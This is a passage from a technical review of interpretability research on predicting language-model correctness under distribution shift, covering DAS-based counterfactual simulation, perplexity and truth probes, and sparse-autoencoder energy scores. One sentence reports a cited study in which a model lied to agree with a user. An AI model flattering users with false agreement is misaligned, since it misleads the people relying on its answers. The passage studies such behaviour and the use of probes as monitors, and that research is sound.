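They then search for the place where the model stores the variable, using a method called Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). DAS looks in the residual stream, the vector that a Transformer keeps for each token and updates in every layer. It performs interchange interventions on pairs of prompts, called the base and the source. If r_base and r_source are the two vectors, the base continues with

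r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

The rows of Q are directions at right angles to each other, and QᵀQ r is the part of r that lies along them. For example, if the vectors have two numbers each and Q selects the first, then r_base = (3, 8) and r_source = (5, 1) give r_new = (5, 8). DAS adjusts Q until the output changes as the causal model predicts, while the weights of Llama-3 stay fixed. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that produce the predicted output.

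The resulting location can span one direction or many. For PriceTag, a single direction at the whole-number part of the item's price was enough. The position variable in IOI needed 256 directions at the second occurrence of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12, and the country variable in RAVEL needed 1,024.

In the last step, researchers use the new prompt as the source and prompts from the verified set as bases. Suppose the new prompt is "Then, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the shop. Du Fu decided to give a book to". The answer, Li Bai, is in first position. A verified prompt mentions Alice and Tom, and then Alice gives away a pen, so its answer is Tom, in second position. If the new prompt's state really contains "first", copying it into the verified prompt should make Llama-3 output Alice, although Alice is the wrong answer there. Researchers repeat this with k verified prompts and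 compute

score = (number of predicted outputs) / k.

A score of 0.9 would suggest that the original answer was correct, and a score of 0.1 that it was wrong. A variant uses the probability of the first few output tokens instead of counting matches.

PriceTag has two intermediate variables, one check for each bound, so researchers test them separately. Suppose Llama-3 answers "yes" when asked whether $7.50 lies between $5 and $10. Researchers copy the lower-bound check from this prompt into a verified prompt in which the price is too low, and the upper-bound check into one in which the price is too high. Llama-3 originally answered "no" to both verified prompts, and both answers should change to "yes".

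The method can miss wrong answers, depending on how researchers choose the expected output. In RAVEL, the expected output comes from the model's own answer to the new prompt. If Llama-3 firmly places a city in the wrong country, copying its state should produce that wrong country in the verified prompts as well, and the wrong answer gets a high score. Simulation can therefore detect when an answer does not rest on a clear intermediate value, but not when that value is clear and false. For IOI, Huang and colleagues allow researchers to infer the expected position from the new prompt instead. This avoids the problem, but anyone who can read the correct position from the prompt already knows the correct answer. IOI and PriceTag are therefore useful for testing the method, but no one would need it for those tasks.

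### Simpler predictors

Huang and colleagues compared simulation with three other predictors.

A confidence score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer:

(1/|S|) Σ log cᵢ,

where S is a set of output tokens and cᵢ is the probability of token i. S can contain the first few tokens or only those that state the answer. A temperature setting makes the probabilities flatter or sharper.

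Correctness probing trains a probe on the model's activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers can fit the probe at the last prompt token, the usual choice, or at the location that DAS found for the causal variable.

Value probing also uses the DAS location, but trains a probe there to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". The score is the probability the probe gives its most likely value, so a state that falls between values gets a low score. Value probing takes a single pass through the model, whereas simulation needs a separate run for every verified prompt.

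Correctness probing is the only one of the four methods that needs examples of wrong answers. Simulation and value probing learn from correct answers alone, which helps on tasks where errors are rare.

### Results

Each test set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a predictor could not do well by assuming Llama-3 is usually right. Huang and colleagues chose all the methods' settings using in-distribution (ID) data.

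No method was best on every task with the standard prompts. Simulation reached an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on IOI. On PriceTag it scored 0.907, while a correctness probe at the last token scored 0.955. On MMLU it scored 0.785, while the confidence score reached 0.810.

On the altered prompts, simulation was best in eight of the ten settings. With a different currency sign, the last-token probe fell from 0.955 to 0.627 and the confidence score from 0.793 to 0.631, while simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. With Chinese names in IOI, simulation scored 0.997 and the last-token probe 0.607. With the rephrased IOI prompt, the same probe scored 0.444, so it gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones slightly more than half the time. One exception was the longer UnlearnHP passages, where confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931 and simulation 0.860.

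Huang and colleagues report that simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over prior baselines. Simulation averages about 0.86 over the ten settings, compared with 0.72 for confidence in the first tokens, so the 13.84% appears to be a percentage-point difference from that one baseline. The average gain over the best existing method in each setting is about 6 points. This second comparison favors the existing methods, because a user would not know in advance which one would work best.

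A high AUC-ROC on balanced test sets also makes a predictor look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Half the answers in the test set are wrong, so 80% of the answers it flags are wrong. With lira signs, however, Llama-3 is wrong only 9% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, the predictor would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 correct ones, so only about 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

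### A graded shift: example cities from Vietnam to Suriname

In one altered version of RAVEL, the prompt begins with two example records for cities in the same country, and the model must name the country of a city in a different one. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with examples from seven countries. In the table, confidence is measured on the first tokens at the temperature that worked better.

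| Country of the example cities | Accuracy (%) | AUC-ROC, confidence | AUC-ROC, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Llama-3 answered 90% of the standard prompts correctly. Simulation predicts correctness about equally well as Llama-3's accuracy falls, whereas the confidence score gets much worse. The two methods perform equally well on prompts with Vietnamese cities.

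The paper's main results mix up two rows of this series. The 78% accuracy reported for changed examples is from Panama, but the AUC-ROC values next to it match those for Suriname, where accuracy was 72%. This error makes the shift behind the reported scores look milder than it was, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that simulation does better here.

### Does each change leave the task as it was?

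AIMS's *OOD-Prediction*, an online catalogue entry at Stanford, lists 142,805 released prompts from the five tasks, so other researchers can examine each change. The templates alone show that some changes preserve the task better than others.

The lira signs preserve the task well, since the comparison involves the same three numbers. Replacing the option labels A, B, C and D with "Alfa", "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta" also preserves it well. A poster by Huang and colleagues shows an algebra question whose correct answer is 4. Llama-3 correctly chose B when the options had letters. When code words replaced the letters and the algebra stayed the same, it chose "Delta", which stood for 6.

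The PriceTag version with typing errors abbreviates "between" to "b/t", writes "&&" for "and" and doubles a dollar sign, without altering the numbers. Unlike the standard prompt, it also makes the model's response start with "Answer:". On the standard prompt, Llama-3 can discuss the comparison before reaching a conclusion, and Huang and colleagues read up to 98 tokens of its output. If starting with "Answer:" makes the model answer at once, the fall from 96% to 80% may be due less to the spelling than to losing the chance to work through the problem. Testing the standard spelling with the "Answer:" opening would separate the two effects.

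The rephrased IOI prompt is the most doubtful case. The standard prompt asks for the non-repeated name, which a reader could find without understanding the sentence, by noticing which name occurs once. The altered prompt presents the sentence as a story and asks which of the two characters "likely" receives the object "in the end". A reader would now reason that people usually give things to someone else. This leads to the same name, so the mapping from inputs to answers is unchanged. But the definition also requires the mechanism to stay the same, and judging what probably happened in a story is a different computation from spotting a repeated word. Accuracy also falls most on this version, by 27 points, and some of those errors may come from Llama-3 doing a different task.

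In RAVEL, two examples from the same country might lead Llama-3 to copy that country's name. If both records end in "Suriname", for instance, they fit the rule "write Suriname" as well as the rule "name the country", and the prompt contains no instruction apart from the field names "city" and "country". Copying is always wrong, because the last city is never in the same country as the examples. However, repetition alone cannot explain the results, since two Vietnamese examples repeat their country just as much and lowered accuracy by only one point. Perhaps Llama-3 has learned fewer Surinamese cities and therefore does not recognise the records as pairs of cities and countries. Counting the wrong answers that are "Suriname" would help to show whether copying is the cause.

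The RAVEL version with Japanese field names changes both the language and the example city, which is always in Japan. If accuracy falls, either change could be responsible.

The additional MMLU option, "The correct answer is A", gives the model false evidence. Huang and colleagues removed every question whose answer was A, since otherwise two options would have been right. The new option is therefore always false, and it counts as a background condition because the correct answer does not depend on it. Yet someone unsure of the answer could reasonably take the statement as a hint. A model that gives it some weight is wrongly trusting the statement, which is different from being confused by irrelevant text. Removing the questions with answer A may also lower accuracy by itself. If Llama-3 tends to choose A when it does not know the answer, those guesses are sometimes right in the full set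 but always wrong in the reduced one.

The reworded UnlearnHP prompt requires the model to start its answer with "Book: ". The instruction not to discuss Harry Potter still applies, and a title outside the series would still be correct, but a plain refusal no longer fits the requested format. This adds pressure to name a book, so more than the wording has changed. Lengthening the passage is closer to a background change, although 128 words usually contain more clues to the book than 20 do.

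The correct answers stay the same in all ten settings, at least as Huang and colleagues score them. The way to reach the answer also clearly stays the same for the lira signs and the code words, and probably for the Chinese names. Whether it does is questionable for the IOI story, the misleading option and the required opening "Book: ". Direct tests, such as asking people to solve both versions, could settle some of these cases.

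### The model mechanism may change

Even perfect versions of these prompts would preserve only the task mechanism, and counterfactual simulation works only if the model mechanism changes on some of them. If Llama-3 computed the position or the country the same way on every altered prompt, the scores would all be high and would not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues assume that a model will probably be right if it applies its usual solution and probably wrong if it does not. The second assumption is less secure, because Llama-3 might answer a Japanese-style RAVEL prompt correctly using another mechanism, and there is evidence that models use different circuits for variants of the same task. Llama-3 might also use the same mechanism but store the country along directions that DAS did not find on English prompts. In both cases, simulation would give a correct answer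 a low score. The high AUC-ROC values suggest that this was uncommon in most of the ten settings.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate its behaviour. They found many locations in the model that predicted correctness on in-distribution inputs, but few that still did so on out-of-distribution inputs. Those few were mostly the locations where interventions changed the answer.

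Causal influence alone does not make a representation a good predictor of correctness. Some early-layer representations had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

It may not be necessary either. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that attention patterns predicted how small bracket models behave on OOD inputs without any intervention, and the later study by Li and colleagues found heads that predicted the behaviour but did little to cause it. However, the bracket studies compared many models to predict which rule each one follows, while Huang and colleagues predicted single answers from one model. A feature that merely correlates with a rule across models need not indicate when one model will make a mistake.

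### Reliance on a task model proposed by people

Simulation needs a causal model of the task, which people have to supply. The whole rule is known for IOI and PriceTag, but for MMLU, Huang and colleagues had only a model of the multiple-choice format, in which a position variable selects one of the options. That model does not describe how to solve a problem in algebra or international law, so simulation can detect when Llama-3 has not settled on an option, but not when it has settled on the wrong one for lack of knowledge. This would explain why simulation was no better than the confidence score on the standard MMLU prompts and only slightly better with the misleading option (0.810 against 0.770).

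Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on prior knowledge. They suggest that automated methods could propose causal models, and argue from the MMLU results that even a partial causal model is useful. Their version of DAS also assumes that a variable is encoded linearly in the residual stream, which is not true of everything a language model represents.

The forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* also argues that a causal model can pass its tests and still misrepresent the mechanism of the underlying model. If so, a failed simulation on an altered prompt may show that the causal model was accurate only for the standard prompts.

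In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the methods to another task, with mixed results. They asked two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether programs were correct, and tried to predict when those judgements were right. Their task model has one variable, the model's internal "yes" or "no" about the program, so specifying it requires almost no knowledge of how to check code. They defined shift relative to the fitting data, for example by fitting a predictor on Python programs and testing it on Java solutions to other problems.

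With Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the subspace found by DAS was the best predictor after a change of programming language. Its AUC-ROC was on average 0.04 higher than that of the best non-causal method. This advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss or when the benchmark changed. Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from the subspace and not from the interventions, whereas in the Llama-3 experiments simulation usually did better than value probing. The probe's lead over the confidence score did not grow under shift, as it was 0.11 on familiar languages and 0.09 on new ones.

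Huang and colleagues tested OOD prompts mainly on a single model. They ran three other Llama models only on the standard RAVEL prompts, and did not try simulation on the largest (70 billion parameters) because it required too much computation. Given the results for code, the advantage on altered prompts may not be as large for other models.

### What selecting for accuracy drops does to the conclusions

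Huang and colleagues looked for changes that lower Llama-3's accuracy, so their results cannot show how often irrelevant changes do so. Trying a hundred rewordings and keeping the two that lowered accuracy most would produce a similar table even for a fairly robust model.

The selection also affects the comparison between methods. In the RAVEL series, simulation has no advantage over confidence when accuracy falls by one point, but its advantage reaches 0.19 when accuracy falls by 18 points. If Huang and colleagues had used Vietnamese examples for their main result, they would have reported a tie in that setting. The average gain therefore describes shifts that the model handles badly. These are arguably the shifts that matter most to users, but nobody knows in advance whether the model will handle a new kind of prompt badly.

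Changes that don't affect accuracy would test the method differently. If the model still solves the task as before, simulation should give high scores, but if it has found another way to the correct answer, simulation would wrongly flag that answer as an error. The ten settings were chosen mostly for their errors, so they include few such cases. A fairer sample would be a list of changes that people judge irrelevant, fixed before anyone measures accuracy, with results reported for all of them.

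Defining shift by the task also does not measure its size. Two Vietnamese examples and two Surinamese examples alter the standard prompt in the same respect and leave the task function unchanged, so both are simply out-of-distribution. Huang and colleagues rank the countries by loss of accuracy and suggest that this loss might reflect the size of the shift. But accuracy measures how the model responds to a change, so it cannot also explain why the model responds more strongly to Suriname than to Vietnam. Explaining that difference would require a measure of unfamiliarity that does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

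## Shift measured by perplexity: do models separate true from false statements?

Researchers need a measure of a prompt's unfamiliarity that does not depend on the model's accuracy if they are to explain why a model handles one altered prompt and not another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity, calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text. They altered the spelling and wording of true and false statements and tested whether the model's activations still separated the two groups. Their reference distribution is the model's training data, so "out-of-distribution" (OOD) here means unlike that data.

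Language models often change their answers when someone reformats a question or reorders its options. In their experiment on this weakness, Haller and colleagues distinguish brittle performance, where a model fails to apply sound knowledge, from brittle knowledge, where the knowledge is tied to particular phrasings. They conclude that brittle knowledge probably plays a key role.

### Perplexity and its central assumption

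A language model reads a text as N tokens, u₁ to u_N, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

PPL(u) = exp{ −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) }.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Paris is in France" the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. If the last word is mistyped as "Frnace", suppose the tokeniser splits it into "Fr", "na" and "ce", and the model gives these tokens the probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The product of all six probabilities is then 0.000002, and the perplexity is 0.000002^(−1/6), or about 8.9.

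Haller and colleagues assume that a model that fits its training data well gives low probabilities to text that was rare in that data. They took the idea partly from *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022). Gonen and colleagues had first searched for prompts in the training data of OPT, a language model from Meta, but found only 9 of the 108 prompts for one task word for word. Perplexity can be measured without access to the training data, and it also reflects near matches.

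Gonen and colleagues found that prompts with lower perplexity generally worked better, but the strength of the link varied by task. With the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for sorting news articles by topic, −0.04 for judging grammar and +0.14 for classifying film reviews. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports no definitive correlation in Llama models. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model handles higher-perplexity text worse.

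### Statements, perturbations and probes

The simplest of the four datasets, True-False, contains plain statements on six topics such as cities and animals. The others are MMLU, OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that test common misconceptions). These three consist of questions, so Haller and colleagues joined each question to a candidate answer and labelled the pair true or false.

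They then made altered versions of each dataset:

- Typing errors: between one and five random insertions, deletions or substitutions of characters.
- Punctuation noise: a stray mark after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. At the highest density, a statement might read "The c;ity o;f Par;is is; in F;rance;."
- Negation: a program inserts a "not" or its equivalent.
- "Yoda" word order: a program rearranges clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
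- Translation: a machine translation model renders the text in French or Spanish.

The experiment covered ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, Haller and colleagues used three methods to separate true from false statements. Two were probes trained on the activations at the last token of the statement. One probe was linear, and the other was non-linear, a small network with three hidden layers. The third method, P(True), uses the model's output instead of a trained probe. It gives the model six worked examples, then asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. If the model gives A and B the probabilities p_A and p_B, the score is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

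### New probes for every version

Like the probe for the carried digit on the Italian prompt, a probe fitted on the original statements might fail on misspelled ones only because the relevant direction has changed. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on held-out statements from the same version. A new probe can find a new direction, so a low score is evidence about the model's activations, not just about whether an old probe transfers. Testing a fixed probe on new data is more relevant to people who want to use the probe as a monitor.

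Even with retraining, a low score means only that this kind of probe, with this amount of data, could not separate true from false statements at the chosen layer and token. The information could still be present elsewhere or in a form that the probe cannot detect. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the original statements and kept it for all the altered versions, which favours the original wording if the best layer changes.

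Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who introduced the True-False dataset and the non-linear probe, tested their probes on topics excluded from training. Haller and colleagues mixed the topics before splitting the data. Some of the high initial scores may therefore come from regularities within a topic, such as which countries occur with which cities. Distribution shift might disrupt these regularities more easily than a general representation of truth.

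### How quickly the scores fall

Each version of a dataset gives one point, with its average perplexity on the horizontal axis and the probe's AUC-ROC on the vertical axis. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line through these points and used its standardised slope, β, to measure robustness. A slope near zero means separability barely depends on perplexity, and a steep negative slope means it falls quickly as perplexity rises.

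On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.64 for P(True) and about −0.45 for each probe. The table shows the non-linear probe's slopes and standard errors for four of the ten models.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
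| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.38 ± 0.09 | −0.50 ± 0.19 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |

Across all ten models and four datasets, 38 of the non-linear probe's 40 slopes are negative, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, although Gemma is close to an exception. The sizes of the slopes are much less certain, because each line is fitted to about a dozen versions of a dataset, and five of those contain the same punctuation noise at different densities. For example, two standard errors on either side of the MMLU slope for Llama 3.1 8B give a range from −0.64 to −2.88.

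It is also unclear what the slopes measure. If Haller and colleagues had scaled both perplexity and AUC to a standard deviation of 1 within each set of points, the slope would equal the correlation and could not be lower than −1. A slope of −5.30 rules this out, so the size of the slope must also depend on how far perplexity moves. For example, if AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 in two models while perplexity rose by 10 in one and by 40 in the other, the unscaled slopes would be −0.02 and −0.005, although both models lost the same amount of separability.

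Haller and colleagues call Gemma 3 4B the most robust model. With the linear probe, its slope on all four datasets is 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00. But a flat slope could also mean that the model's perplexity rose enormously or that the probe never separated the statements well. Plotting AUC before and after each perturbation, without dividing by perplexity, would show which explanation is right.

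### Larger models

Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust, because the non-linear probe's slope is much steeper for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for smaller ones. On True-False, the slopes are −0.45 for the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.43 for the 8-billion and −1.53 for the 70-billion, so the claim depends on a single large model. With P(True), the slope gets shallower as model size increases, from −0.71 to −0.64 to −0.37.

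They left out the 1-billion-parameter model because its AUC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The low starting AUC explains the model's flat slope of −0.12 with P(True), but its slope with the non-linear probe was −0.71, steeper than for the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Including it would have removed any steady trend with size.

The choice of layers may also have put the largest model at a disadvantage. Haller and colleagues probed layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth layer from the end and the last layer. These span the second half of the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, but in the 80-layer 70-billion-parameter model they leave a long gap after layer 28. That gap includes layer 33, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) chose for Llama 3.3 70B, also an 80-layer model, because probes there generalised best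 across different kinds of truth.

### Topics and correctly answered questions

The slope of −1.76 comes from 11 of MMLU's 57 topics, a subset chosen to save computation and make the sample size comparable with the other datasets. Haller and colleagues report a slope of −0.53 for the same model and probe on what they call the full dataset. The choice of topics may explain much of the difference, since the 11 include all three high-school history topics, which have some of the steepest slopes.

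Haller and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each of the 57 topics. They describe sociology and marketing as robust and well separated, in contrast to world history. Sociology has a slope of −0.57 and world history −2.04. Marketing has the highest initial AUC, 0.91, but its slope of −0.79 is steeper than those of 34 other topics. Some of the topics with the flattest slopes had little separability to lose. Virology, for example, has a slope of −0.05 but an initial AUC of only 0.59.

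The length of the questions explains part of this pattern. The three history topics, professional law and professional medicine have the five longest average texts and also the five steepest slopes. Their texts are on average five to eleven times as long as those in sociology. History questions often quote a long passage, so a perturbation may make them harder for the model to process for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of history.

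Haller and colleagues found that topics with lower initial perplexity were not more robust, and inferred that more coverage in training may do little for robustness. But lower perplexity may also reflect longer statements rather than more coverage. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and the five topics with the longest statements all have below-average perplexity. Comparing topics with statements of similar length would test the inference more fairly.

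Haller and colleagues also ran the comparison on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in their original form. The probes separated true from false answers better on this subset, but the slope was −0.67, similar to the −0.53 for all questions. A correct answer on a benchmark therefore does not guarantee that the probe will still work after a perturbation. The slightly steeper slope is not evidence that these representations are more fragile, because the higher initial score leaves more room to fall.

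### A check against public training data

Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, has published the Dolma corpus on which it trained the original OLMo models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes Dolma as three trillion tokens of English. This allowed Haller and colleagues to compare perplexity with a direct count. They divided each statement into all its overlapping sequences of six tokens, called 6-grams, and looked up how often each occurs in the corpus. If a statement has m such sequences, g₁ to g_m, and c(gᵢ) is the count of the i-th, its score is

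log( (1/m) Σᵢ c(gᵢ) ).

Across the True-False dataset and its altered versions, the average score correlated at −0.69 with the perplexity of OLMo 7B Instruct (p < 0.05), so versions with fewer matches in the corpus tended to have higher perplexity. The paper gives 10 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 12 versions. Even if the versions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to −0.9.

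The misspellings themselves could also explain the correlation. A wrong letter breaks every 6-gram that contains it and raises the text's perplexity under any good model of English. So the two measures might agree on misspelled text even if perplexity were a poor guide to how often an ordinary sentence, or something like it, occurred in training.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides broader support for the assumption. The study compared the probabilities that models gave to single words with counts from the models' training data. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in those probabilities. The test words came from ordinary sentences, so damaged spelling cannot account for the result.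 However, most of the models were small, and none had been trained to follow instructions.

Haller and colleagues repeated their main analysis for OLMo 7B Instruct with 6-gram counts in place of perplexity. The slopes were 0.36 for P(True) and 0.91 for the non-linear probe, and they are positive because a high count means the text is familiar. Separability still fell as text became less familiar, so the finding does not depend on perplexity alone.

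The paper describes this decline as steeper than the one with perplexity, but the perplexity slopes it uses for comparison, −0.64 and −0.46, match those of Llama 3.1 8B. The perplexity slopes for OLMo 7B Instruct are −0.54 and −1.37, so the decline with counts is shallower for both methods. The mistake does not affect the direction of the result.

### Other influences on perplexity

Perplexity depends on how the tokeniser divides a text. In the earlier example, the three pieces of "Frnace" had a joint probability of 0.0001. If the tokeniser had kept the word whole and the model had given it the same probability, the sentence's perplexity would have been 26.6 instead of 8.9. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) repeats the principle from earlier work that per-token perplexities are not comparable when text is divided differently. Dividing the total log-probability by the number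 of characters would avoid the problem in this example.

An error also raises perplexity less when the text is longer. If "Paris is in Frnace" came after 36 tokens that were about as predictable to the model as the correct sentence, the error would raise the perplexity only from 3.2 to 3.7. A few typing errors in a history passage therefore count as a small shift. If they lower AUC as much as they would in a short statement, the slope is steeper, which may be another reason the long topics have steep slopes.

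Nine of the ten models had received further training to follow instructions. This training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so they no longer simply reflect how common the text was in the original corpus. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) used the perplexity of the base model, the version before this further training, to check whether text was out of distribution. Haller and colleagues tested both versions only for OLMo 7B. The non-linear probe's slope on True-False was −1.45 for the base model and −1.37 for the instruction-tuned one, so the choice of version made little difference in this case.

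*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared methods for detecting distribution shift on 14 pairs of English datasets. Methods based on a language model's probabilities, which include perplexity, were better than methods based on a classifier's confidence at detecting changes in background features such as style, but worse at detecting changes in meaning. Most of the perturbations here change only the form of a text, so perplexity is relatively well suited to them.

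Translation is the clearest exception to the overall pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the AUC more sharply than the other changes did, but it did not measurably raise the perplexity of the True-False statements. One possible reason is that the model supports both French and Spanish. Another is that the tokeniser may split French and Spanish words into more pieces. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) explains how finer splitting can make perplexity artificially low for a language that a model has not learned, although its example involves a different script.

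### Perturbations that change the meaning

Haller and colleagues describe their perturbations as preserving meaning, but one of them, negation, reverses it. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, so its label has to change from true to false. With the labels changed, the task is still to judge whether a statement is true, but it now includes the extra step of processing the negation.

Negation hardly affected the AUC of either probe. Haller and colleagues suggest that the representations are robust to negation, but a probe retrained on negated statements cannot show this. Suppose a model's activations encode only whether Paris and France belong together, not whether the statement contains "not". A probe trained on the original statements learns that a match means "true". Every statement in the negated version contains a negation, so a new probe learns that a match means "false" and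 separates true from false statements just as well. P(True), whose answer options have fixed meanings, did lose AUC on negated statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probes transferred well in the middle layers, but in layers 4 to 10 the AUC was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. The early layers apparently did not yet take "not" into account when representing truth. Retraining the probes on the negated statements could have hidden this, because the new probes could have reversed direction.

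Other perturbations may change the meaning by accident. A random substitution can turn 1815 into 1816, and a translation model may choose the wrong term. Such errors make some labels wrong, which lowers the AUC even if the model represents truth perfectly. If 10% of the labels in a balanced dataset were wrong at random, a perfect probe would score 0.90 instead of 1. Asking people to judge a sample of the altered statements would show how much of the decline comes from these errors. Punctuation noise is less likely to change the meaning because it leaves every letter in order, although Haller and colleagues acknowledge that such text is unlikely in normal use.

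### From separability to knowledge

Poulis and colleagues cite Haller and colleagues and agree that truth probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed. They made the task harder instead of corrupting the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple facts worked almost perfectly, but separability fell when the model had to count how many cities in a list were in a given country. Misspelling a statement may also add a step to the computation without changing the correct answer, since the model may have to work out which word the writer meant before it can judge the fact.

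They also found that asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the direction that separated true from false. Haller and colleagues presented the statements without such a question for their two activation probes. A model that is only processing a text need not compute whether it is true by the last token. Repeating the experiment with a question before each statement would test whether noise prevents the model from evaluating truth even when prompted to, or only when unprompted.

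Ying and colleagues caution against concluding too much from failed probes. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 when a model lied to agree with a user. But a probe trained on all kinds of statements together did well on every kind, so the separate probes had missed a shared direction. Haller and colleagues avoided this transfer problem by training new probes, but noise in the training examples could still make a good direction harder to find. Training a probe on the original and altered statements together might recover some of the lost performance.

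Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls knowledge, not whether a statement is true. On this view, a misspelled name could lower a probe's score because the model fails to recognise the name, even though it still stores the fact and can retrieve it when the name is spelled correctly. Such a retrieval failure would be closer to what Haller and colleagues call brittle performance.

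Haller and colleagues selected the correctly answered questions using the model's answers to the original wording, so that experiment lacks the most relevant comparison here, between the probe's failures on misspelled questions and the model's own answers to them. If the model still chose the right option where the probe failed, its knowledge would have survived in a form the probe could not read. If it chose wrongly, either retrieval or storage could have failed, and restoring only the correct spelling of the key name would help to distinguish them.

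## Shift measured inside the model: sparse autoencoders and typing errors

Perplexity is computed from a model's output probabilities and depends on how the tokeniser divides the text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead looked for signs of unfamiliar text in the model's activations. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from familiar text and expected that, on unfamiliar text, an SAE would use more features, reconstruct the activations less accurately, or both.

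### A model trained without typing errors

Suresh and colleagues first built a case in which the shift was hard to dispute. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million characters of TinyStories, which GPT-4 wrote, and then tested it on stories with typing errors. Out-of-distribution (OOD) here means unlike the model's training data. They did not expect stories written by GPT-4 to contain typing errors, but they do not report checking, which they could have done with a spell-checker.

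They chose a percentage of words and put one error in each. An error swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation, so the word's length stayed the same. The model also read text one character at a time. The table shows why this matters, using the same assumed split of "Frnace" as before.

| Tokens | "France" | "Frnace" |
|---|---|---|
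| Single characters | F, r, a, n, c, e | F, r, n, a, c, e |
| Pieces of words | France | Fr, na, ce |

When tokens are pieces of words, the misspelling adds two tokens and moves every later word two places along. If the activations change, the cause could be the wrong letters or the different split into tokens. When tokens are single characters, both versions have six tokens and the later text stays in place. An inserted or deleted letter would still move the later text by one place, so the errors also had to preserve length. Haller and colleagues used insertions and deletions on models with ordinary tokenisers, so their results combine the two effects.

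Some typing errors produce a familiar word in the wrong place, such as "no" for "on", but most produce strings that probably never appeared in the model's training data.

### The energy score

For an activation x, the SAE computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the activation as Dz. Its training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

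The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero but lets the number of active features vary. Some other SAEs fix the number of active features. Suresh and colleagues excluded that type because that number was one of the things they wanted to measure.

They combined their two signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

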